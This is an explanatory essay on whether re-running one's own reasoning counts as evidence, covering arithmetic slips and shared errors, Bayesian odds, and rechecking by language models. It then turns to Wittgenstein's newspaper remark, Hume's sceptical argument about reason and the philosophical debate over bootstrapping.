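# When Re-running One's Own Reasoning Counts as Evidence

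## What could running the same reasoning twice add?

Rechecking means working through a question again to find out whether an earlier answer is right. Bookkeepers do it with sums, mathematicians do it with proofs, and AI language models now do it constantly, often because a user has asked whether they are sure. Suppose someone multiplies 47 by 68 on paper and gets 3,196, then covers the sheet, multiplies again and gets the same answer. Most people would then trust the figure more, but it is not obvious how much evidence the second result adds, because the same person got it by the same method from the same two numbers.

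A *run* is one pass through a piece of reasoning, from the question to an answer. A *recheck* is another run, or a review of an earlier one, done to find out whether the earlier answer is right. A *source* is anything whose outputs people take as information, such as a thermometer, a witness, a memory or a language model. People who rely on their own arithmetic are using themselves as a source.

### Slips and shared errors

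Suppose the person doing the multiplication has a brief lapse of attention. They multiply 8 by 7, write down the 6 of 56 and forget to carry the 5, so they get 326 instead of 376 for 8 times 47, and 3,146 for the total. On another attempt their attention might lapse somewhere else, or not at all, and the new total would probably be different.

Suppose someone multiplying 47 by 68 misreads the 7 as a 1. They correctly multiply 41 by 68 and get 2,788. Whether a second run helps depends on where it starts. If they go back to the original page, they may read the figure correctly this time, unless the handwriting is bad enough to mislead them twice. But if they copied "41" onto scrap paper and start from there, they will get 2,788 again.

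Or they believe a wrong rule, for instance that both partial products line up under the units column, so they add 376 to 282 and get 658. Taking more care doesn't help here, because a worker who follows this rule will get 658 every time unless they make a careless mistake.

The forgotten carry is a *slip*, an error that varies by chance from run to run. The wrong rule produces a *shared error*, which has a cause common to several runs, so those runs tend to go wrong together. A misread figure can be either, depending on whether the misreading recurs.

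Children's subtraction shows how regular a shared error can be. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) drew on the work of thousands of students to catalogue "bugs", or small faults in a student's procedure. One student may borrow in every column, perhaps after a series of examples that all needed borrowing. Another reaches a step that an incomplete procedure cannot handle, such as taking one from a zero, and improvises a way past it. Knowing a student's bug makes it possible to predict which problems the student will get wrong and which wrong digits will appear. Brown and VanLehn accepted that a bug existed only if it generated the answers to an entire test. They used "slip" for things that students did unintentionally. *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, which covers more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, likewise traces many of the errors to wrong strategies rather than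 misremembered number facts.

Adults who calculated for a living made both kinds of error. *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article about the machine Charles Babbage was building to produce mathematical tables, describes a comparison between Taylor's printed logarithms and a French manuscript that other people had computed separately. The Project Gutenberg edition credits the article to Babbage, but *Automatic Computation*, a study of Babbage's methods, confirms that Dionysius Lardner wrote it. The comparison exposed nineteen errors in Taylor's tables. Lardner traced eighteen of them to six forgotten carries and six carries made where none belonged, some of which spoiled the entries that followed. Chance errors seldom fall in the same place in two separately computed sets of tables, so they show up as disagreements when the sets are compared.

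The same comparison would have missed the error in the position of the star χ Cephei. Two people had separately computed the position for the Astronomical Society's catalogue, and their results agreed in every figure. An examiner went through the catalogue and did not notice the error. Some discrepancy then made the astronomer Francis Baily suspicious, so he recomputed the position and got the same wrong number. He discovered only by accident, when he went over the working again, that he had made the same mistake. Something in the calculation evidently made the mistake easy to make, since copying cannot explain it. Copying does explain another case that Lardner reports, in which thirteen sets of logarithm tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 all contained the same six errors.

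Researchers can sort a language model's errors in much the same way, by putting one question to it many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually took at least 30 answers per question from a fixed model and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a model's tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance is its tendency to scatter among the options. Variance's share of the total error runs from 0, where the model errs the same way every time, to 1, where none of its errors are consistent. A low share therefore indicates shared errors rather than slips. Among the models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the share rose as the model's reasoning got longer. In the Qwen3 family, larger models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though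 the trend on the hardest was noisy. Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the shares may have changed, but the method still separates bias from variance, which accuracy alone does not.

### Credence and odds

Someone who has finished a multiplication usually has some confidence in the result, short of certainty. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, as a number between 0 and 1. Odds express the same thing as a ratio, the credence that the claim is true divided by the credence that it is false, so a credence of 0.75 amounts to odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to change the odds after an observation:

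new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

The University of Dundee's *Doping posterior odds* works through the example of a drug test. Two in every hundred athletes dope, so the odds that a given athlete dopes are 1 to 49. A positive test is 19 times as probable for an athlete who dopes as for one who does not. After a positive test, the odds are 19 × 1/49, or 19 to 49, and the credence that the athlete dopes is 19/(19 + 49), or about 0.28. This is much higher than the initial 0.02, but the athlete is still more probably clean than not. If a positive test had been equally probable for both kinds of athlete, a likelihood ratio of 1, the odds would not have changed. As the University of Dundee's *Updating odds* explains, evidence that supports two competing claims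 equally should not shift anyone's belief from one to the other.

In a recheck, the claim is that the first answer is right, and the observation is that the second answer matches it. The likelihood ratio therefore compares the probability of a match if the first answer is right with the probability of a match if it is wrong. The second probability is much lower for the person who forgot a carry than for the person with the wrong rule, and estimating it requires a model of how often errors coincide.

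### Why mathematics is an odd case

The product of 47 and 68 could only have been 3,196, whereas an athlete might or might not have doped. A valid proof makes its conclusion certain given its premises, and standard probability theory accordingly gives every logical truth a probability of 1, which a second run can't raise. But someone multiplying by hand can still be unsure whether they followed the rules correctly, and evidence can bear on that because it is an ordinary fact about a fallible reasoner.

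Philosophers call such evidence *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how reliable one's thinking is rather than about the question itself. In the standard example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* presents it, a pilot named Aisha correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get them right only half the time. The altitude is not evidence about how much fuel is in the tank, and someone on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to worry about their own arithmetic.

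Suppose Aisha's readings entail that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Learning about the altitude takes none of the readings away, so her total evidence still entails it. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, she must go on believing that she can reach Hawaii. Yet many epistemologists think she ought to suspend judgment. If rationality requires both, she must break one of its rules whatever she does. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that Aisha may be confident about the fuel while doubting her reasoning. This respects all her evidence, but she would then head out over the Pacific believing both that she will make it and that her evidence probably does not support this.

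People ordinarily respond with caution to doubts about their own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses David Christensen's case of a doctor who settles on a diagnosis of embolism and then realises that she has not slept for 36 hours. If she is rational, she will lower her confidence somewhat and either go over the case again or ask a colleague. The colleague is her *peer* if, before any disagreement, she would have judged the two of them equally likely to be right about the question. Her caution follows a general policy of treating oneself like a measuring instrument and matching one's confidence to one's expected reliability. Rechecking makes most sense on some view like this, because nobody can raise a credence that is already 1. Even David Hume's mathematician, who grows surer of a proof each time he goes through it, must have started below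 certainty.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. Because the draw is partly random, the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the output never varies.

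The same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes giving a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The number of other requests on the server affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference in a sum can change which token the model picks. Once the engineers removed that dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical. Under those conditions, a second run is guaranteed to match the first.

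A model computes each token from the text so far, including any errors it has already written. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured one effect of this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as the words came up, turn after turn. Then they planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, even though each turn was scored only on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason before they answer were not affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds that a written counter remained reliable where the running total failed. This fits the difference in work, since the counter only requires adding one at each turn, while the total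 requires a lookup and a two-digit sum. These experiments tested new steps in a long task, not the re-examination of old ones, so they establish only that errors in a model's context can lead to further errors.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares two replies to a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then forces an interpretation of each line to fit. The reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues and chooses the coffee bean.

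Anthropic's *Context windows* defines a model's context window as the text it can draw on while writing, including the response in progress. In an ordinary chat, the window holds the conversation so far, so a user who asks "are you sure?" gets a *same-context recheck*, in which the model's earlier answer is still in the window. The reasoning behind that answer may be missing. In the period of Claude 4.6, Anthropic's software normally removed the reasoning from earlier turns and kept the answers. Newer Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, can still use the earlier reasoning if the developer's program sends it back unaltered. Otherwise, they answer without it.

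A *fresh run* means asking the model the same question in a new conversation, where nothing carries over from the first, including its earlier answer. A person redoing a multiplication on paper can cover the first attempt but cannot so easily forget it. Still, the same trained model produces both runs, much as the same person did both multiplications.

When a person or a machine reworks a problem and reaches the same answer, what determines whether the match is good evidence that the answer is right or just repeats the first error? What can a language model reasonably conclude when it re-derives an answer that a user has challenged?

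## Why does a second copy of the same newspaper confirm nothing?

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) describes a person who buys several copies of the morning paper "to assure himself that what it said was true". Most readers see at once that this is silly, but explaining why takes longer, partly because it isn't always silly.

The book consists of numbered remarks, many of which read like arguments between Wittgenstein and an imagined opponent. The newspapers appear in remark 265, which begins with a dictionary-like table that exists only in someone's imagination. A real dictionary can justify translating one word by another, and the opponent suggests that the imaginary one gives a "subjective justification". Wittgenstein answers that justification consists in appealing to something independent. The opponent replies that a traveller who is unsure of a train's departure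 time recalls how the timetable page looked, and so checks one memory against another, and asks whether the imaginary table isn't the same.

Wittgenstein says no, because picturing the page helps the traveller only if it produces a correct memory. If nothing could test the picture, it could not confirm the remembered time. He then makes the newspaper comparison, and nearby remarks give similar cases. One person tries to find out the time by moving the hand of a clock until its position looks right, and another justifies the dimensions of an imagined bridge by loading the materials in imagination. In each case the person's own opinion determines the result of the test.

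### What the remark was for

Wittgenstein was arguing against the possibility of a private language, one that nobody else could understand because its words refer to sensations only the speaker can know. A secret code doesn't count, because someone might crack it. Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. He has no way to tell whether he is using "S" correctly, since whatever seems right to him will be right, and he concludes that he can't talk about "right" here. Remark 265 answers a reply that a defender of private language might make, that the diarist simply remembers what "S" stood for.

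Many commentators have answered that memory is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* rejects this reading because a memory, accurate or not, has to be of something that existed independently of the remembering, and nobody has shown that the diarist ever gave "S" a meaning to remember. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, notes that philosophers disagree even about what the argument is.

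Sums do not have this problem, because 47 times 68 has a product whether or not anyone remembers it. The remark's reasoning about checks can therefore be judged separately from its conclusion about sensations. It has roughly four premises:

1. A check justifies an answer only if it appeals to something independent of that answer.
2. The check must tend to produce correct results.
3. It must be possible to test those results in some other way.
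4. A second copy of a newspaper is not independent of the first, because the same press printed both from the same text.

The second copy gives its buyer no further reason to believe the report, because the two copies are as likely to match if the report is false as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.

The demand for a further test is the most doubtful premise. Suppose a thermometer on the seabed sends up readings that nobody can ever go down to check. The readings are still evidence of the water's temperature if thermometers of that make work at that depth. An oceanographer needs some reason to think they do, but tests of other thermometers can provide it.

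Recalling the timetable is a better check than the newspaper comparison might suggest. Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, quotes unpublished notes by Rush Rhees, an editor of the *Investigations*, who accepted that a traveller can check a memory by picturing the page, "because that is not mere imagining". The traveller once saw a real page and can look at it again. A traveller who mixes up the digits of a time they repeated aloud may still remember correctly how the column looked. But if they misread the page, both memories will contain the same wrong time.

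### Misprints and false reports

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer objected to the newspaper example in "Can There Be a Private Language?", a 1954 symposium with Rhees. Ayer saw nothing absurd in checking one newspaper against a different one. Even in a town with only one morning paper, he added, some copies might have misprints that others lacked, and then it would be sensible to buy several and compare them.

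Munz finds this unconvincing because a reader can detect misprints by other obvious standards, and it is unclear which copy would count as the original. Rhees thought Ayer had missed the point, since Wittgenstein wanted an example in which it makes no sense to speak of checking. These replies may protect the argument about private language, but neither shows that Ayer's shopper learns nothing from a second copy, since a reader whose copy has a smudged figure can read it in a clean one.

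How much the reader learns from a check depends on which errors might have occurred. Suppose the newspaper reports that a council voted 15 to 12 to close a swimming pool. The table shows which errors each of four checks could expose.

| What went wrong | Reading the same copy again | A second copy | A rival paper using the same reporter | The council's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader misread the figure | Often | Often | Yes | Yes |
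| One copy has a misprint | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The printer set the wrong figure for every copy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The reporter misheard the result | No | No | No | Yes |
| The chair miscounted the hands and announced the wrong result | No | No | No | No |

Whether a check is independent depends on the kind of error in question. A second copy of the newspaper can reveal a misprint that affects only the first, but it will repeat anything the reporter misheard. If a reader thinks there is a 4 per cent chance of a misprint in their copy and a 6 per cent chance that the reporter got it wrong, buying every copy in town can deal with the first risk but will never reduce the second. Wittgenstein's comparison is strictly correct only for a buyer who has already ruled out misprints and misreadings, or who cares only about whether the reporter was right.

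Likewise, the two separate computations of χ Cephei's position protected the star catalogue against copying errors and most slips, but not against whatever made that one mistake easy to make.

A check can also fail because its result would not change what the checker does. In lectures in 1940, Wittgenstein imagined people who fetch coloured objects after consulting colour charts that they show to nobody. If the colours on the charts all changed, or turned grey, and the people still fetched the right things, then the charts were never justifying their choices, however carefully the people looked at them. Much the same is true of someone who redoes a sum but would write down the first answer whatever the second was.

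### Where checking stops

Ayer also objected, more generally, that any series of checks has to end with someone relying on an unchecked act of recognition. The traveller can read the printed timetable at the station, but has to recognise the figures. A passer-by could read them aloud, but then the traveller would have to recognise the words. Ayer asked why relying on unchecked recognition should be acceptable at the end of a long series of checks but not at the start.

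Ayer used the example of a Robinson Crusoe, alone on an island, who makes up names for animals and for his own sensations. Crusoe can use only his memory to judge whether today's sensation is the one he named last week. Ayer argued that it does not follow that Crusoe cannot identify the sensation, or that it makes no sense to call his identification right or wrong.

Rhees's answer relies on the difference between what nobody has checked and what nobody could check. People seldom look up a departure time they remember clearly, and usually they don't need to. But they know what it would be like to find that they had remembered it wrongly, and that is why it makes sense to call the memory correct. Rhees did not know what such a discovery would mean for a purely private sensation. Clegg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Verification and Private Languages*, complains that this reply reinforces a doubtful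 picture of Wittgenstein as a verificationist, someone who ties a statement's meaning to the possibility of verifying it. Readers who reject verificationism will want a different answer to Ayer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a lifelong Crusoe could invent a language, because he lives in a world that exists apart from his impressions of it, and he can remember or forget what happens there. The private diarist has nothing comparable. A "memory" of what "S" meant cannot create a meaning that was never there, so the question of whether the memory is trustworthy does not arise.

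Ayer's general point seems correct for arithmetic, where there is a right answer. If every check needed its own check, no one would ever finish checking. But some checks are better to stop at than others. The traveller at the station relies on eyesight, which seldom fails in the same way as a memory for departure times, so agreement between them is informative even if nobody tests the eyesight. Recalling the time twice also ends in an unchecked recognition, but the same mistake can produce both results. The traveller needs a check that would probably have come out differently if the remembered time were wrong.

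Wittgenstein gives his diarist a check of this kind. The diarist finds that whenever he seems to have the sensation, a manometer shows his blood pressure rising. He can then tell that his blood pressure is rising without the manometer, and he can use the manometer to check whether he is right. It now makes no difference whether he has identified the sensation correctly. The manometer readings support his claims about blood pressure, but they are not evidence for or against his claim that this is the same sensation as before.

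### Hume's algebraist

Two centuries earlier, David Hume observed in "Of scepticism with regard to reason", a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, that no mathematician is expert enough to trust a result completely on first discovering it. The mathematician's confidence grows each time he runs over the proof, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when the whole learned world agrees.

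Hume says that the rules of mathematics are certain but that people can make mistakes in applying them. He treats reason as a kind of cause that naturally produces truth unless something interferes. A careful reasoner therefore has to consider how often his understanding has misled him and adjust his confidence to match. The sleepless doctor does the same when she treats her own judgement like a measuring instrument.

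Hume argues that even easy sums are less than certain. A long addition can be broken down into additions of two numbers. If each of these were certain, the total would be certain too, and nobody thinks a long total is certain. A clerk who gets each small addition right 999 times in 1,000, with errors occurring at random, has only about a 61 per cent chance of completing 500 of them without an error.

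To explain why friends add more confidence than another private run, Hume says only that each adds new probabilities, drawn from past experience. The newspaper case suggests a fuller explanation. Another run can catch a slip, but an algebraist who misunderstands a rule will probably misapply it again, whereas his friends may have learned it properly. On this account, their approval is worth more only if they work through the proof and don't share the misunderstanding. Even near-universal assent can mean little, as with the London logarithm tables that contained errors copied from one another.

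Hume says merchants rely less on the skill of their accountants than on the "artificial structure" of the accounts. He does not describe the structure, but double-entry bookkeeping fits. The clerk enters every transaction once as a debit and once as a credit, so a wrong figure in one entry leaves the two totals unequal. But if the clerk forgets a sale altogether, the totals still balance, so the method cannot catch that error.

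### Doubts about doubts

Hume argues that reason, left to itself, would destroy confidence. Someone who allows for his own fallibility has judged how fallible he is. That judgement is fallible too, and Hume thinks this new doubt must weaken the original belief a little further. The estimate behind the new doubt is also open to doubt, and so on without end. He concludes that nothing of the belief can remain, however strong it was and however small each reduction.

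Few people have admired the argument. *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, a paper on this part of the *Treatise*, quotes the philosopher David Stove calling it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Critics have accused Hume of an elementary mistake about beliefs about beliefs.

The mistake is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the algebraist thinks he gets nine in ten proofs of this kind right, and so has a credence of 0.9 in this one. Then he begins to doubt the estimate. Perhaps his true rate is 0.95 and perhaps it is 0.85, and he thinks the two equally likely. His credence in the proof should then be

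0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.9

which is what it was before. He has become less sure of his reliability without becoming less sure of the proof, because the estimate might be too low as easily as too high.

Doubts can be lopsided. If he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that his rate is 0.9 and a 20 per cent chance that he is tired and it is only 0.5, his credence should be 0.82. But then he has a specific reason to think he may be less reliable than he supposed, and he need not have another such reason at the next level, or at every level after that.

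The algebraist's proof can be valid even if he has misjudged how good he is at proofs. He therefore doesn't have to multiply his credence in the proof by his credence in his estimate of himself, which would lead to Hume's steady decline. If he is 90 per cent sure of each independently, the product, 0.81, is only the probability that both are right.

The argument has another gap, because an endless series of reductions need not bring a credence down to zero. If the first reduction lowers a credence of 0.9 by 0.05 and each later one is half the size of the one before, the total loss never exceeds 0.1, so the credence never falls below 0.8.

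When the algebraist runs over his proof again, he might find a mistake, so finding none gives him some reason for more confidence. The endless doubts come from merely reflecting that his last estimate was fallible. That reflection adds no new observation, so Bayes' rule gives him no reason to keep changing his odds.

Still, Hume's first step holds up. If someone starts out certain, doubt about their reliability can only lower their credence, because nobody can be more than 100 per cent reliable. Any real possibility of error must bring that credence below 1, for proofs as much as for weather forecasts.

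Hume was also right that we can check our understanding only by using it. The pilot with too little oxygen has to judge whether she is thinking clearly with the same impaired brain. If she then asks how well she judges her own clarity, the impairment can mislead her again. Thomas Reid, an early critic of Hume, was harsh about the sceptical arguments but agreed that we cannot defend reason by reasoning.

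Hume expected people to keep their beliefs, because after the first or second round of doubt the reasoning becomes strained and loses its influence. He took this as a sign that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought. This loss of influence explains why the algebraist stays confident, but not how much confidence is justified. To judge that, he needs a record of his past successes and failures. Unless someone else has checked his work, he has to use the understanding he is assessing to decide which answers were right.

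## Can a source show that it is reliable by agreeing with itself?

A mathematician like Hume's could go back over all his old proofs, find no mistakes, and conclude that he is very good at proofs. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, which means concluding that a source is reliable from a track record whose "correct" answers came from the source itself. Hardly anyone thinks it works, but people disagree about where it goes wrong. The word has two other uses. Statisticians use it for a method of resampling observed data, whose history *Uncertainty Quantification* (Lopes, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) traces back to 1979. It also appears in the charge of "easy bootstrapping", which Tal's *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping* explains as the charge that people who split the difference with peers can turn irrational opinions into rational ones too easily.

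### Roxanne and the fuel gauge

The standard example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000). Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable. She has never looked into whether it is, and has no reason to think so or to think otherwise. One morning she looks at the gauge and reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.

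She does the same every day. When the gauge reads "¼", she believes that the tank is a quarter full and again concludes that the gauge is right. Eventually she adds two more steps:

4. The gauge has been right every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

She has only looked at the gauge, without putting a dipstick in the tank or noticing how much petrol it takes to fill it.

Vogel's target was *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. On this theory, Roxanne seems to do nothing wrong. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing what it indicates about the tank. Step 3 follows logically from those two beliefs, step 4 adds up the days, and step 5 is an ordinary inference from a long,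 unbroken record. Yet it seems obvious that she has learned nothing about whether the gauge works.

Most reliabilists add that a belief is not justified if the believer has good reason to doubt it. Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* that this doesn't help, because Roxanne has no evidence against the gauge. She only lacks evidence that it is reliable, which reliabilists don't require.

It is also not enough to object to the generalisation at the end. In a variant by Titelbaum, Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either reliable or always wrong, so she needs only one reading. If the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, the gauge is not always wrong, so it must be reliable.

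### Knowledge that comes too easily

Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects every theory on which people can get knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable, not just reliabilism. In one of his examples, someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and then infers that it is not a white table with red light shining on it. That conclusion follows, but nobody can find out about the lighting that way.

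Cohen also imagines testing his own colour vision. A helper shows him a coloured card. It looks red, so he believes that it is red and concludes that his eyes got it right. He can go through the whole pack this way and give himself full marks every time. The example counts against John Pollock and Jim Pryor, who are not reliabilists. They hold that if something looks red to someone, that is enough to justify believing it is red, unless the person has a reason for doubt.

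A rule that excludes Roxanne's reasoning has to say that people must know a source is reliable before it can give them knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains why a rule that requires them to know this, but not to know it first, may be too weak. Coherentists think that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. As James Van Cleve noticed, a coherentist could say that Roxanne comes to know what is in the tank and that the gauge is reliable at the same moment, when her whole set of beliefs becomes coherent enough. She would then satisfy the weaker rule with exactly the same reasoning as before.

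But if we must always know that a source is reliable before we can learn from it, it is hard to see how anyone could get started. As Ayer pointed out, every series of checks ends with something unchecked. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, concludes that we have only three options: accept that knowledge of a source's reliability is easy to get, deny that people know everything they can see follows from what they know, or accept scepticism.

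### Which step is the mistake?

The first step open to objection is step 2, where Roxanne comes to believe that the tank is full. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) argues that she should not have believed this, because she had no reason to trust the gauge about anything. On his view, using a questionable source to judge its own reliability is no worse than using it to judge how much petrol there is.

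Barnett makes this precise with *expected reliability*, the same kind of weighted average that Hume's algebraist needed when he was unsure of his own success rate. Suppose Roxanne thinks it equally likely that the gauge is always right and that it is right only half the time. Its expected reliability is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

If she has no other information about the tank, her credence in each reading should also be 0.75. She can then read the gauge every day for a year without becoming any surer that it is always right.

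Now suppose she trusts each reading a little more than she should, with a credence of 0.9. Over a long series, she must then expect about 90 per cent of the readings to be correct. She can only expect that if she is 80 per cent sure that the gauge is always right, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Her confidence that the gauge is always right has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 only because she trusted its readings too much.

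The same mistake is possible with a source that deserves trust. In Barnett's example, Charles has a barometer that is equally likely to be 95 per cent reliable or perfect, so he should be 97.5 per cent confident in each reading. Instead, he treats every reading as certain, and after a hundred days he concludes that the barometer is perfect. To avoid this, he needed a rule about how confident to be in each reading. A rule against believing unverified sources would not have stopped him, because he knew that the barometer was good.

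Barnett's diagnosis may lead to scepticism if people also need prior reasons to trust their eyes and memories. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, also objects that the demand for prior reasons over-intellectualises knowledge. A three-year-old can presumably see that a ball is red without having any views about colour vision. Barnett responds by applying the demand only to external sources, such as gauges and other people, and not to people's own faculties. He accepts that people could then use those faculties to verify themselves. Anyone who thinks that Cohen's test with the coloured cards is as hopeless as Roxanne's will find this hard to accept.

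Jonathan Weisberg's "No Feedback" principle rules out the last step of the argument, where Roxanne concludes that the gauge is reliable. Roughly, if evidence is too weak to support a conclusion, drawing other conclusions from it and counting those as well does not strengthen the case. Roxanne's evidence is a list of readings, such as "full, ¼, ½". A broken gauge could have produced the same list, so the list does not show that the gauge is reliable. Her beliefs about the tank came from the list, so they add no further support.

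This sounds right, but Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a blanket ban on such reasoning is unwarranted and that milder restrictions would stop Roxanne. Barnett worries instead that if the principle only blocks the last step, Roxanne may still believe that the gauge was right ten days in a row. A gauge that picked at random among five readings would do that about once in ten million tries, so it would be very odd to accept the ten successes and remain undecided about whether the gauge works. Barnett notes that Weisberg, replying to an objection from Roger White, allows that the reasoning might have to stop earlier.

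Titelbaum objects to the procedure as a whole because Roxanne could not have got an unfavourable result. He calls this a *no-lose investigation* and defines it by three conditions. The investigator starts with no justification for a claim. She knows in advance that by a certain time she will have found no justification for denying it. She also knows that if the claim is true, she will have justification for believing it by then.

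He illustrates this with a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening describing his conquests. The jester must tell true stories if the rumour is true and make up convincing ones if it is false. He tells many stories, and all of them happen to be true. If the king could learn something from each story, he could put them together and conclude that the rumour was true. But he had arranged to hear such stories whatever the facts were, so he has no more reason to believe the rumour than he had before.

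Vogel had considered a similar suggestion and offered a counterexample. People who ask themselves whether they are conscious can only ever get the answer yes, but they surely know that they are conscious. Titelbaum replies that they were already justified in believing it when they asked, so his first condition is not met. A more serious problem is that, as Titelbaum thinks, anyone who wants to rule out every no-lose investigation without becoming a sceptic has to either deny that justification carries over to whatever follows from justified beliefs or give up the idea, central to reliabilism, that a belief's justification can depend on facts the believer has no access to. A determined reliabilist might prefer to accept some no-lose investigations.

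The core of Titelbaum's complaint does not depend on any theory of justification. Roxanne will record a match whether or not the gauge works. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even a thousand matches would not change her odds that the gauge works.

### Can reliabilists defend themselves?

Some philosophers accept that bootstrapping can produce justified beliefs. Van Cleve argues that the only alternative is scepticism. William Alston held that if our senses are reliable, we can use their track record to justify believing that they are. But he admitted that one could say the same of crystal-ball gazing. The argument therefore doesn't help people decide which sources to trust, which is usually why they ask whether a source is reliable.

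In *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, Briesen recommends a different defence, that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process. Anyone who does what Roxanne did will conclude that their gauge is reliable, even if it is broken. Since the method often leads to false beliefs, reliabilists can say that it doesn't justify anyone's belief, not even Roxanne's true one.

Vogel had raised three objections to this defence. One was that every step Roxanne takes is supposed to be reliable, so it is unclear how the whole process could be unreliable. Weisberg's principle offers an answer by identifying a faulty step. Another was that reliabilists can describe a process however they like. Identifying a maple through an office window can be described as recognising a familiar tree with good eyesight, which is reliable, or as classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which sounds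 unreliable. Briesen answers that reliabilists have to find the right level of description anyway, and that this should settle Roxanne's case too. That is a fair reply, but reliabilists do not yet have a way to find the right level.

Vogel's remaining objection was that reliabilists need circular arguments to answer scepticism. Briesen thinks they need them only to show that our beliefs about the world are justified. Without such arguments, reliabilists can still say that these beliefs are justified because reliable processes produced them. Being unable to show this is a real loss, though some of reliabilism's rivals have the same problem.

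All of these writers' answers have drawbacks, but they disagree mostly about what justification is. They can all agree that Roxanne should check her fuel gauge against a dipstick.

### Two judges at the races

Two people can also bootstrap when they disagree. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) imagines two friends who watch a long series of races between two horses. Beforehand, each thinks the other is an equally good judge. They decide separately who won each race and then compare their verdicts, but they never learn the official results.

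Suppose two friends judge the same questions, and whenever they disagree, one of them is 70 per cent confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she will expect to have been right in about 70 and her friend in about 30. She will become very confident that she is the better judge, even though she has only compared her friend's verdicts with her own and counted most of the differences as her friend's mistakes.

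Elga calls this absurd, and says it would be just as absurd even if she had judged the races better, because the comparison gave her no sign that she had. He points out that his argument has the same form as the objection to reliabilism. He concludes that she should be only 50 per cent confident in each disputed verdict.

This follows from what she believed at the start. If she thought the two of them equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, then the expected reliability of her own verdicts in those cases was 50 per cent, and she made Charles's mistake with the barometer when she went up to 70. If she also knew, for instance, that the weather was very hot and that her friend, unlike her, can't think straight in the heat, Elga's conclusion would change. Other details can matter too, as when two friends get very different totals for a restaurant bill.

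By comparing their picks, the judges can work out the minimum number of mistakes they have made. When they name different winners in a two-horse race, exactly one of them is wrong, though they can't tell which one from the disagreement alone. If they disagree about 40 races in 100, they have made at least 40 mistakes between them, and more if they were both wrong about any of the other 60.

### Is doing a sum twice bootstrapping?

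Someone who multiplies 47 by 68 twice and gets 3,196 both times looks a little like Roxanne, because the same person supplied both the answer and the check. But Roxanne wanted to know whether her gauge was reliable, while this person wants to know whether the product is right.

Someone who repeats a multiplication produces a new figure, which will probably be different if the first one contained a slip, so a match is some evidence that the answer is right. Roxanne never had two results to compare, because she took her belief about the tank from the gauge and then noticed that the gauge agreed with it.

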